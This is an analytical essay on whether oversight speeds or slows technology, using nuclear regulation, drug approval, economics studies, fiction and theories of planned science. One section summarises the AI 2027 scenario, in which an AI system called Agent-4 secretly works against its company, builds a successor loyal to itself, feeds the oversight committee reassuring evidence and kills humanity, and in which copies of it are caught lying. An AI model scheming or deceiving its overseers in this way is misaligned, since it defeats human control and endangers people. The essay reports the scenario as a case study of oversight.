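# Does oversight speed up or slow down technology? Evidence from fiction, history and economics

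## What oversight is and how it can change the pace of research

Oversight of technology is the supervision of research, or of the resulting products, by people with the power to permit, forbid, fund or direct the work. A governance body is a council, committee, board or agency that holds this power, such as a hospital ethics committee or a company board that can stop a project. Oversight is political when the supervisors are elected officials, governments or bodies that answer to them.

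People often claim both that weak oversight lets research run faster but invites reckless experiments, and that central councils make research safer but slower. Each claim has a part about speed and a part about accidents, and one part can be true without the other. A council that funds research as well as checking it might make research both safer and faster, and research in a country with no rules might be neither safer nor faster if nobody will invest or buy there.

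Nuclear power in the United States is a current example of the first claim. A company that wants to build a commercial reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety agency. In May 2025 President Trump widened a second route for test reactors. He ordered the Department of Energy, which develops energy technology and runs national laboratories, to write its own quicker procedures and to approve at least three reactors by 4 July 2026. Four reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by that date. The last took eight months from groundbreaking, according to its builder, Aalo Atomics, and the Department of Energy (2026) cited the programme as an example of how regulatory reform can speed innovation. On the other half of the claim, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Red, white and glowing blue* that small companies had rushed their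 tests and that some people feared for safety. One company, Valar Atomics, switched on its reactor inside a tentlike structure in the Utah desert. It is unclear whether the department's oversight was weak or only quick, since the department has its own nuclear safety rules.

Medicine is the standard example for the second claim. Drug agencies practise premarket review, which means the maker must show that a product is safe, or safe and effective, before selling it. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah (2025), in *Regulation and Innovation*, reviewed the research on such rules for the British innovation agency. They concluded that drug regulation has generally held back the development of new drugs by adding cost, risk and delay, but has also given buyers some assurance of quality.

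### Restraining and directing oversight

Restraining oversight can delay work, set conditions on it or stop it, usually through licensing or ethics review. Directing oversight sets goals and supplies the money, people or orders to reach them. Arguments about whether oversight slows technology often go wrong because one side is thinking of restraint, such as licensing, and the other is thinking of direction, such as the Moon landings.

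A single body can both promote a technology and regulate it, as the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did for twenty years. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to keep atomic energy in civilian hands. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and gave the commission the job of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the regulators tried to protect the public without "imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

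An early permit showed how the two jobs conflicted. Ponangi and Lutz (2025) describe the case in *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*, written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later named Fermi 1, in Monroe County, Michigan. The AEC's expert safety committee warned that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The commission kept the warning from the governor of Michigan and from the congressional committee that supervised it. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the commission then issued a "conditional" construction permit.

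The congressional committee asked its staff for remedies, and they proposed holding public hearings on permits, publishing safety reports, and separating the regulators from the promoters. Congress adopted the first two in 1957. The staff thought separation was premature while the industry was so young, and the AEC agreed in a 1961 study. Supporters and critics of nuclear power did not agree on separation until the early 1970s, after a decade of criticism that the AEC's safety rules were too lax. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The AEC's two successors began work on 19 January 1975. The NRC took over regulation, and a research and development agency took over most of the rest (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

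The permit shows one way direction can weaken restraint, because the officials who wanted the reactor built also decided who could read the safety report. A single permit does not prove that the double role made the AEC careless in general. The Department of Energy's pilot programme brings back some of the old arrangement, because the department both promotes new reactors and authorises the test models. The programme is also weaker evidence for the first claim than it appeared above. It was given a lighter procedure and a presidential deadline at the same time, so the eight months may be due as much to direction as to the lack of restraint.

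### Discovery, development and use

Pace is how fast a technology moves through discovery, development and use. Oversight can speed up one stage without speeding up the next. Aalo's "zero-power" demonstration, a chain reaction too weak to produce useful heat, belongs to development. The discovery stage came in the 1930s, when physicists discovered fission, and the test has not reached the use stage, because no customer yet gets electricity from it. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) wrote in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, after the third start-up, that the hard part was still to come.

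Reactors need a separate licence for commercial use. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets companies use data from the government's test programmes when they apply for one. Applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements, and must identify any difference in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety, according to the agency's announcement, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). So the rule may help faster development lead to faster commercial use, but how much it helps will depend on how closely the commercial reactors resemble the test reactors.

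Researchers have no direct gauge of pace. They count things that stand in for it, and every stand-in has a blind spot.

| Measure | Stage it mostly reflects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Discovery | Secret and commercial work; whether a result is right or matters |
| Patents | Discovery and early development | Trade secrets; inventions that nobody goes on to use |
| Approvals | End of development | Projects that firms dropped before applying; technologies that need no approval |
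| Time to market | Development | Products that never arrive; work done before the clock starts |
| Cost | Development and use | Who pays; the harm that a costly test prevented |

Whether oversight appears to speed up technology can depend on how progress is measured. Rubashkina (2014), one of the studies that Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah summarise, examined environmental regulation in European manufacturing between 1997 and 2009. Patents rose with regulation but productivity did not, so the rules would appear to have sped up technology only to a reader who looked at patents.

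Accidents are even harder to measure, because serious ones are rare. Suppose each start-up of a test reactor had a one-in-twenty chance of a serious accident, a rate no regulator would accept. There would still be about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of four start-ups in a row without one. The four successful starts of 2026 are therefore very weak evidence about safety, even though they are good evidence about speed.

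### Six channels

In *Taxonomy of Regulatory Types and Their Impacts on Innovation*, McEntaggart, Etienne and colleagues (2020) reviewed the academic literature for the British business department and identified five mechanisms through which regulation can affect innovation: compliance costs, incentives, market conditions, capital, and signals about what is desirable. They had to devise much of the scheme themselves because the studies they read seldom explained why a rule had the effect it had. Regrouping these mechanisms around pace and adding government funding and relocation gives six channels.

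Oversight's most familiar effects are delay and compliance costs, which by themselves slow research down. McEntaggart and colleagues imagine a rule that sends all research staff on a long training course. The firm loses hours and fees that it could have spent on research, and it may also hire fewer researchers, since each new one costs more. Prieger (2002) studied American telecommunications from 1984 to 1997 and linked strict regulation by the Federal Communications Commission to less innovation in services. The burden is also uneven. In a study of American and British drug companies between 1960 and 1980, Thomas (1990) concluded that regulation reduced the research productivity of small firms, while large ones gained because they faced less competition.

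Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what the rules are, what they will be, or how officials will apply them. It also slows the pace, especially for projects that need a large investment and take many years to pay off. Uncertainty is different from strictness, since a firm can plan around a severe rule it understands but has to guess what the first rules will be in a field that has none. McEntaggart and colleagues did their own case studies, which included driverless cars and online health services. They heard of firms from different industries that could not tell which of them had to comply with which rules, and that sometimes became too cautious to work together.

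Oversight can also redirect effort, which speeds up one line of work and slows others. Kesidou and Wu (2020) linked stricter environmental rules in China to more patents on pollution control. Kneller and Manderson (2012) concluded from British data that strict environmental rules directly reduced how much it made sense for firms to invest in other kinds of innovation. The net effect could be to speed up or slow down research. Much depends on how officials write the rule. Rules that set a goal and leave the means open tend to go with more innovation than rules that prescribe the means. Some inventive effort may also go into getting around the rule.

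Oversight can speed up research by building public and investor trust. If buyers are afraid of a new product, a safety rule can reassure them and enlarge the market, which gives firms a reason to develop the next one. This effect should be strongest at the stage of use. It also depends on how strict the rules are. Viscusi and Moore (1993), among others, argue that moderate liability encourages innovation by making consumers more confident, while very strict liability discourages firms from developing radical products. People often cite Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a local example of oversight helping an industry. The city passed a biosafety ordinance and later became a centre of biotechnology.

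Directing oversight works through money and coordination, which speed up whatever the director has chosen. The AEC shared the cost of early power reactors with the utilities, and in 1957 Congress added insurance and limited liability to attract private investors. These tools may well matter more than rules do. McEntaggart and colleagues note that scholars who study government policy as a whole tend to give regulation, apart from patents, a smaller role than funding. But the chosen goal takes people and money that could have gone to other lines of research, which may slow as a result, and the added speed is wasted if the goal is badly chosen.

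The last channel is the movement of work elsewhere. Strict rules in one place can send researchers and firms to another, which slows the pace at home and speeds it up abroad. The global pace may barely change, or it may fall if the work moves somewhere less suited to it. The risk of accidents moves with the work and may grow. Work can also move without crossing a border. Ponangi and Lutz report that by August 2025 the Department of Energy had picked 11 projects from 10 new companies for its pilot programme, and the test reactors in those projects could go ahead without an NRC licence.

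Most rules work in several ways at once. A product safety rule raises a firm's costs and also its customers' confidence, and which effect is larger depends on the firm's size, the competition it faces and how worried its customers were to begin with. The effect can also change over time. McEntaggart and colleagues found that many regulations tend to hold innovation back in the short term and that a number of them help it in the long term. Two careful studies of the same rule could therefore disagree because one covered two years and the other fifteen.

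### The missing comparison

Saying that oversight slowed a technology means comparing what happened with what would have happened without that oversight, which nobody can observe. It is similarly hard to estimate how long Aalo would have taken under the NRC. The agency's past reviews are a poor guide, because the reactors it licenses tend to be larger than test reactors and because Aalo was working to a national deadline.

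The effect of faster review is also hard to isolate in the case of COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators used a "rolling review", in which they assessed trial data as it came in instead of waiting for a complete file. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah credit the procedure with boosting research and innovation. That is plausible, but governments were also spending heavily on vaccines at the time, and every company involved had unusual reasons to hurry.

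Two statistical methods go some way towards solving the problem. A natural experiment is a rule change that hits some groups and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so that researchers can compare the two. A difference-in-differences comparison sets the change over time in an affected group against the change over the same period in an unaffected one:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (unaffected group after − unaffected group before)

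When the US Food and Drug Administration moves one type of medical device to a lighter class of review, researchers can estimate the effect by comparing it with similar devices that were not reclassified. In an invented example, patents on the reclassified type rise from 20 a year to 32, while patents on the similar devices rise from 20 to 25. The estimated effect of the lighter review is the difference between the two increases, 12 minus 5, or 7 patents a year. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if the agency had not changed the rule. If officials chose the reclassified type because its technology was already advancing rapidly, the estimate is too high.

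Few technologies offer so neat a comparison, so the evidence on the two claims comes from several kinds of source. Novels and films reveal what people assume about councils and lone laboratories, but they can't measure the effects of oversight. Theoretical models show the conditions under which each claim would hold. Case histories of genetics, dangerous experiments and crash programmes trace the steps from a decision to its result, though historians tend to choose disasters and triumphs over routine approvals. Comparisons between countries cover far larger differences in oversight than any single rule change, but countries differ in so many other ways that the cause is hard to identify. Statistical studies are the best source for the size of an effect, but they are narrow. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah complain that most of them look at one type of regulation in one well-established industry.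 By contrast, the record of AI since 2023 shows company boards and governments trying to oversee a technology that is still developing quickly, but it covers only a few years and has no unaffected group for comparison.

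## Councils and unsupervised laboratories in fiction

### Councils that hold knowledge back

Francis Bacon described a research council several decades before the Royal Society existed. In his *New Atlantis*, published in 1627, European sailors reach an unknown island and learn about its college of science, Salomon's House. The college has 36 fellows. Twelve sail abroad, pretending to be from other countries, and bring home books and experiments. The other 24 work in groups of three. After the whole college meets, one of these groups, the Lamps, directs the next experiments.

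The fellows also consult on which discoveries to publish. They swear to conceal the rest, and reveal only some of these secrets to the state. Bacon thus reverses political oversight by letting the scientists decide what the government may know. Discovery on the island is fast. The college has boats that travel under water, some ability to fly, and fires that burn in water. The council slows the use of inventions, because the fellows tour the cities and announce only those they think fit. It probably slows the rest of the world a little too, since the island collects foreign knowledge and gives almost nothing back.

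Bacon never shows the council making a decision. He mentions no invention that the fellows withheld, and no quarrel, leak or accident, although they test poisons on animals and breed new species. He gives them good judgement and perfect discretion. According to Rawley's note to the reader, Bacon meant to add a system of laws for the island but never wrote it, so it is unclear who, if anyone, could overrule the fellows.

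A council can also slow science by paying for it. Leo Szilard (1961), the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, described this in his story "The Mark Gable Foundation", which he dated 1948. The narrator advises Gable, a rich man who thinks science is advancing too quickly, to set up a foundation with $30 million a year. Researchers who make a convincing case can apply to it for grants, and ten committees of twelve scientists will judge the applications. Gable should take the most active scientists out of their laboratories to sit on these committees, and pay the very best $50,000 each to chair them. He should also give about twenty $100,000 prizes a year for the best papers.

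The chairmen and the prizes would cost $2.5 million, so more than nine-tenths of the money could still go to research. The damage comes from the committees and from how applicants respond to them. The committees take 120 leading scientists away from research to read applications. Everyone who needs money then moves to problems that look promising and are almost certain to produce something publishable. Output may rise greatly for a few years, but then the obvious problems run out and, in the narrator's words, "science would dry out". Researchers who follow the fashion get the grants, and those who ignored it learn to follow it.

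Szilard therefore imagined a form of directing oversight that slows discovery while seeming to speed it up. Anyone who counted papers during the first few years would call the foundation a success. His worry is close to Michael Polanyi's case against planned science, and it was aimed at real legislation. The narrator remarks that the bills then before Congress to create a National Science Foundation would serve perfectly well as a model. Szilard's assumption that applicants have nowhere else to go is doubtful. The story has only one foundation, whose committees all prefer safe projects, and a second funder willing to take risks would undo much of the harm.

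Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* (1955) is about a council that slows technology by removing danger. An organisation called Eternity exists outside time and, under its Allwhen Council, rewrites history to reduce human suffering. Its agents look for the smallest intervention that will achieve the change they want. One agent, Andrew Harlan, made a young man miss a lecture on mechanics. As a result, the man never took up solar engineering, a simple invention came ten years late, and a war in the next century never happened. Each change is easy to defend, but together they keep humanity comfortable and on Earth, because Eternity repeatedly edits out space travel. By the time people leave Earth for good, other species have already taken the galaxy.

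Harlan learns this from Noÿs Lambent, a woman from the far future whose people can look at the histories that Eternity has erased. She knows what would have happened without Eternity's caution, as no historian could, so the novel can present the harm it caused as fact. But Asimov also chose how severe that harm would be, by having rival species arrive just in time to make the delay fatal. In an empty galaxy, the same caution would only have delayed humanity by some centuries.

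In *The Peace War* (1984), Vernor Vinge imagines a ban that fails. Administrators at a Californian laboratory gain control of a device that can enclose anything in an impenetrable sphere. They use it to disarm the world's armies and then rule as the Peace Authority. They forbid the research they fear, above all in biology and high-energy technology. Fifty years later, scattered inventors called Tinkers have moved far ahead of the Authority in electronics and computing, which need little power and are easy to hide. Paul Naismith, who invented the sphere generator, finds a way to make the spheres using computation instead of the enormous amounts of electricity the Authority uses. The Tinkers build portable generators and bring the Authority down.

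The ban holds back the forbidden fields, but it also redirects talented people into a field that nobody can police. The Authority has had no serious rival for half a century, so it has had little reason to improve its machines. The plot depends on Vinge's premise that clever software can replace the electricity that the Authority controls. If every sphere had still needed a power station, the Tinkers would have lost.

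### Places without oversight

The underwater city of Rapture, in the video game *BioShock* (2007), has almost no restraint on research. The industrialist Andrew Ryan builds it after the Second World War and promises its residents, including scientists, freedom from governments and moralists. The geneticist Brigid Tenenbaum discovers a sea slug that secretes ADAM, a substance that can rewrite human cells. Frank Fontaine, a businessman and smuggler, pays for her research and sells injections that give people powers such as throwing fire. To produce more ADAM, the researchers implant slugs in young girls. Customers become addicted and then deranged, and by the time the player arrives in 1960, a civil war has ruined the city.

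Research in Rapture is fast because no ethics committee protects the subjects and products are sold without prior review. But the absence of rules may not have caused the collapse. The game's writers decided that ADAM would drive people mad, and a harmless ADAM would have made Rapture look like a triumph. The city also strictly banned contact with the surface, and Fontaine grew powerful by smuggling. Ryan later seized Fontaine's company. Rapture therefore had a government, though an erratic one, and the patron of its most dangerous research knew what he wanted to sell.

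The animated series *Arcane* (2021–2024) has both a governing council and an unsupervised laboratory. The council rules Piltover, a wealthy city of inventors, and has little control over Zaun, the poor city beneath it. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Arcane* entry, a Piltover scientist called Jayce experiments illegally on magic crystals. His academy expels him for a time after burglars disturb his equipment and cause a large explosion. He continues with a colleague, Viktor, and succeeds in controlling magic with science, which he calls Hextech, and his former doubters acclaim him. A few years later, Hextech has made Piltover prosperous and Jayce is on the council. Heimerdinger, an old and cautious scientist on the council, wants much longer study before anyone uses the newest inventions, and his fellow councillors vote to retire him.

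In Zaun, the crime boss Silco pays the alchemist Singed to develop Shimmer, a drug that turns people into monsters. Singed experiments on animals and people and answers only to Silco.

The story fits both popular claims less neatly than it first seems to, even though the council obstructs Hextech and the unsupervised alchemist produces horrors. The council's ban delays Hextech only briefly, and the council then speeds it up with money and approval. Jayce ends up sitting on the body that oversees his own invention, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated them. Piltover also has its share of disasters. Besides the first explosion, one of Viktor's experiments kills his assistant, and the first season ends with Jinx, Silco's adopted daughter, attacking the council chamber with a weapon she has built around a stolen Hextech gemstone. Singed lacks restraint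 but not direction, because Silco gives him a goal and money.

The writers also decided that Jayce would be right about the crystals. If his second attempt had destroyed the academy, the council's original ban would have looked wise, even though the councillors would have known no more about magic when they imposed it.

### Scenarios written as forecasts

Some recent fiction includes dates and probabilities. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story of AI development over the following years. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so its picture of oversight has reached people who could set up real oversight.

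By October 2027 in the story, an American company called OpenBrain depends on an AI system, Agent-4, for nearly all its research. OpenBrain's safety team suspects that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

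AI 2027 has two endings, and two committee members changing sides would turn one into the other. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that don't work, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor gives the committee reassuring evidence, gains more and more autonomy, and eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the second, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, who catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down.

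The slowdown is short. Agent-4 could make AI research go 70 times faster than humans alone, while its safer replacement makes it go 20 times faster. By February 2028 a later version makes it go 200 times faster, and OpenBrain is ahead of DeepCent again. It catches up partly because the President uses the Defense Production Act, an emergency economic law, to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. That raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Oversight first slows OpenBrain enough that it loses its lead, then helps it regain the lead by directing computing power to it. The happy ending therefore can't show what the vote would have done by itself.

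The authors say they first wrote the ending that seemed most plausible to them, which was the disaster. They then chose an outcome in which humans remain in control, went back to the vote, and worked out what would most likely lead there. They add that they don't recommend this path.

They have also revised their forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. His co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It acknowledged that China had apparently not merged its AI projects on the scenario's schedule, and that the forecasters' biggest error concerned how prominent AI would be in public opinion.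 They have also changed a premise. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, because no single company dominated the race at the start of 2026.

None of these revisions tests the Oversight Committee. The date of its vote is still in the future, and the authors now say their forecasts assume AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes any slowdown by governments.

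In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, and they delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The two countries dominate a Consortium of countries that steers the research. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they hold it for several years at about the level of the best human experts.

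The Consortium has more power than OpenBrain's committee but no voting rule. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to learn on the job. Companies must publish their research, so experts everywhere soon hear of it. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

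*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that this is not a procedure. Under the plan, each country could wreck the other's computing industry but would lose its own in doing so. The critic argues that no government would accept such a risk without knowing how the two would settle their disputes, and sees little reason to expect wise decisions from a body that weighs opinions by bargaining power. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would improve on the present. The reply may be right, but it doesn't explain why the Consortium decides so well in the scenario.

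This is because the authors assumed it would. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario just assumes the government does what they recommend. Alexander adds that foreign governments still behave naturally, and obstruct America when they have reason to. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

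Whether Plan A is slow depends on what it is compared with. Plan A predicts a race if its proposals aren't adopted, and compared with that race it delays superintelligence by ten years. But the scenario's economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and Alexander notes that this "slow" world moves much faster than the future that most enthusiasts for rapid progress imagine. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology would have to say that the Consortium speeds it up enormously.

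Plan A also depends on Vinge's premise being false. Alexander writes that the inspectors could probably find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% for secret projects. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that a secret project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the deal, and would struggle to use the legal AI systems without inspectors noticing. A commenter on the launch announcement thought the main danger was that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for a superhuman AI, which is roughly what Naismith does with his spheres. Kokotajlo's side answered that the plan also tries to slow down progress in algorithms. Vinge and the AI Futures Project agree that banned research overtakes permitted research if ingenuity can replace the input that the authorities control, but they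 disagree about whether it can, and fiction cannot settle that question.

### What fiction can and cannot teach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the standard case against learning from stories in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He objected to people who begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and, though they know the films are invented, reason from them as a historian would reason from a real war. He argued that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, while a novelist has to pick one and fill it with vivid detail, and every added detail makes the whole less probable. Starting from the film and correcting for its exaggerations doesn't help much, because people tend to stay too close to where they started.

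His argument applies with some force to councils and laboratories, because disasters make good drama. Suppose that one unsupervised laboratory in a hundred has a serious accident, and that a novelist is fifty times as likely to write about that laboratory as about any other. About a third of the novels (50 out of every 149) will then feature a serious accident, although only 1% of the laboratories have one. Novelists are even less constrained than this, since they can invent both the laboratory and the accident.

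A hero who defies the authorities and turns out to be right, as Naismith and Jayce do, also makes a better plot than one whom an ethics committee sensibly stops early on. Popular fiction would therefore be full of reckless laboratories and obstructive councils whether or not either claim was true, so the number of such stories is hardly evidence for those claims.

The best reply is that people often learn from invented cases. A thought experiment can show that something isn't bound to happen, or reveal which assumption an argument depends on. Anyone who believes that more money and more expert review must speed up science has to say which of Szilard's steps would fail. His story doesn't show that grant committees slow science down, but researchers can check several of its steps, such as how much time good scientists spend judging applications and whether committees prefer safe projects.

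A set of scenarios can serve a similar purpose. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, arranges its scenarios along two axes: the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the most advanced development is. Separating the two allows for a few large projects that move very fast and for scattered developers who move slowly, both of which the popular claims tend to rule out. The paper also includes a dull future, the "Plateau", in which AI runs into technical limits and models in 2026 still fumble basic reasoning, which has already turned out to be wrong. Unlike the fictional city of Rapture, a scenario with dates can be tested against events.

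War games have the further advantage that no single author controls all the moves. A player representing a rival government can refuse the deal the designer hoped for. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The *AI 2027* team also ran tabletop exercises, and found that they had to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing the subject.

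The designers of a game write its rules and its starting position. If ten groups of officials played out the October 2027 meeting and eight voted to keep using Agent-4, that would be some evidence about how officials decide when a rival is two months behind. The designers would have decided beforehand whether Agent-4 was dangerous, so the votes wouldn't be evidence of that.

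## Theoretical arguments and models

Theorists are as free as war-game designers to choose their assumptions, but unlike the designers, they have to state them. Critics can then change an assumption and work out whether the conclusion still follows. The oldest theoretical dispute about oversight and the pace of technology, between two scientists in Britain, was over whether anyone should plan science at all.

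### Planned science

J. D. Bernal, a Marxist physicist who studied crystals, thought that science did far less good than it could because nobody organised it. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1939) gave eight chapters each to what science does and what it could do, including how to reorganise research, pay for it and plan a strategy for it. He estimated that Britain spent only about 0.1% of its national income on research. He called the "frustration of science" a very bitter thing that showed up as disease and early death for most people (preface, quoted in Tyabji, 1999, *Science or Society?*). The New York Review of Books later described the book as a "Baconian gospel", though unlike Bacon's fellows, Bernal did not want to keep discoveries secret.

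In his essay *The Social Function of Science* (1938), Bernal argued that hunger, slavery and war continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. Other evils, including some diseases, seemed incurable, but he thought a serious and well-funded scientific drive could find their causes. This is a case for oversight that directs research, which Bernal expected to speed up both discovery and the use of discoveries. But in science, he wrote, "Not orders, but advice, determine action". According to The Spectator (1949), he believed research must be "to some degree centrally, but democratically, planned".

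Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester, visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and came back appalled by its political direction of research. He wrote against Bernal from 1939 onwards, and in 1940 British opponents of planning founded the Society for Freedom in Science. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) sets out his best-known argument at length, using the example of a group of helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Sharing out the pieces fails because few of any one helper's pieces fit together, and giving everyone a full set of duplicates is hardly better. The fast method is to let them all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. If one person directs every move, the group can do no more than that person could do alone.

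Polanyi thought scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's results and adjusting their own plans. He concluded that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill".

Fehér points out in *Science and Liberalism* that the jigsaw shows only that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it does harm. The harm in Polanyi's example comes from a director who replaces the helpers' judgement with his own. A director who bought better lamps and hired more helpers would speed the work up. Unlike jigsaw pieces, a telescope also costs money that someone has to allocate. Harvey Brooks, an American physicist who advised presidents, concluded in a remark quoted in *Science Policy and Its Myths* that science is always planned, either deliberately or as a by-product of other decisions.

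Polanyi also argued that nobody can steer research towards useful results, because nobody can foresee them. When asked on a BBC programme in January 1945 what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story is good evidence that no planner in 1900 would have chosen Einstein's problem for its uses. But the bomb came from a project whose goal a government had chosen. Polanyi knew this. He explicitly excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and allowed that scientists might willingly serve a public purpose in an emergency. His argument is therefore mainly about discovery, while much of Bernal's is about development and use.

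That division depends on a sharp line between pure and applied science. Fehér notes that Polanyi assumed this line but never proved it existed. She cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who found that military and commercial problems had contributed even to Newton's theory of gravitation.

Polanyi's third piece of evidence came from his own experience. In 1945 the committee that distributed government grants to British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi sat on the chemistry panel and found its list vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research, and almost nothing happened. One recommendation was for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned it to Polanyi, the university's professor of physical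 chemistry. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices. It is weak evidence, because the panels had no money to give and no power to insist, whereas Bernal's planners would have had both.

Polanyi also accepted authority in science. He wanted referees to reject unsound papers and grants to go to the most promising people and subjects, as judged by scientific opinion. He admitted that this would sometimes suppress original work for a time, but thought the risk worth taking. Szilard's fictional foundation would have met his standard, since leading scientists judged every application, yet science dried up under it. Polanyi's theory is a much weaker defence against cautious colleagues than against politicians who choose research topics badly.

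### Learning from mistakes

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, had a similar distrust of central foresight and used it to argue against restrictive oversight. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try something new until they have shown that it will do no harm. Such a rule slows technology, and Wildavsky argued that it also makes people less safe, because trials are how people find out what is dangerous and what protects them. Often the same thing is both dangerous and protective. A vaccine may injure a few people and save many more, so a regulator who blocks it because of the injuries leaves everyone exposed to the disease. He added that richer societies are generally safer, with better housing and hospitals, so lost growth also leads to more deaths.

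He preferred resilience (the ability to recover from whatever goes wrong) to anticipation (preventing particular harms). He accepted anticipation where people can foresee a danger and know what to do about it.

If Wildavsky is right, the second popular claim is half wrong, since central councils would make research slower without making it safer. Whether he is right depends on what kind of errors the trials produce. People can learn from an error if it is small, they notice it soon and they can stop the harm. A drug that makes ten volunteers ill within a week meets all these conditions. A chemical that causes cancer after thirty years does not, because millions of people may have used it before the first cancers appear. An escaped virus might be noticed at once and still be impossible to contain.

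David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that it is hard to control a technology at the right time. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of the car, whose worst problem, according to an Edwardian royal commission in Britain, was the dust from untarred roads. Strict regulation at that point would have slowed the technology for the wrong reason. Later generations understood the pollution and congestion much better, but their cities were already built around driving.

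Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency, and one exception is CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Industry had used them for half a century when governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. Within ten years rich countries had almost stopped making them, largely because manufacturers found substitutes.

His own remedy was to favour technologies and policies whose mistakes are quick to find and easy to correct. Wildavsky's trial and error works under much the same conditions. A governance body could therefore accept Wildavsky's argument and still have a role, such as keeping early trials small and making sure someone reviews the results.

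### When review saves time

Oversight can also speed up a technology by preventing an accident that would have stopped it. Suppose a project takes T months and a safety review adds d months. An accident would halt the whole field for L months, and its probability is p without the review and q with it. The average time to completion is then:

without review: T + pL

with review: T + d + qL

Review speeds the field up when (p − q)L is greater than d. The length of the project, T, drops out.

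Suppose a review delays a technology by three months and an accident would halt it for 36. If review cuts the probability of an accident from 5% to 1%, it prevents an average of 0.04 × 36 = 1.44 months of delay, which is less than the three months it takes, so it slows the technology down. If review cuts the probability from 10% to 1%, it prevents an average of 3.24 months of delay and speeds the technology up by about a week. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any real technology.

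Even when review saves time on average, nine in ten unreviewed projects have no accident and finish three months earlier than they would have with review. Most researchers would therefore conclude, correctly, that review only delays their own projects.

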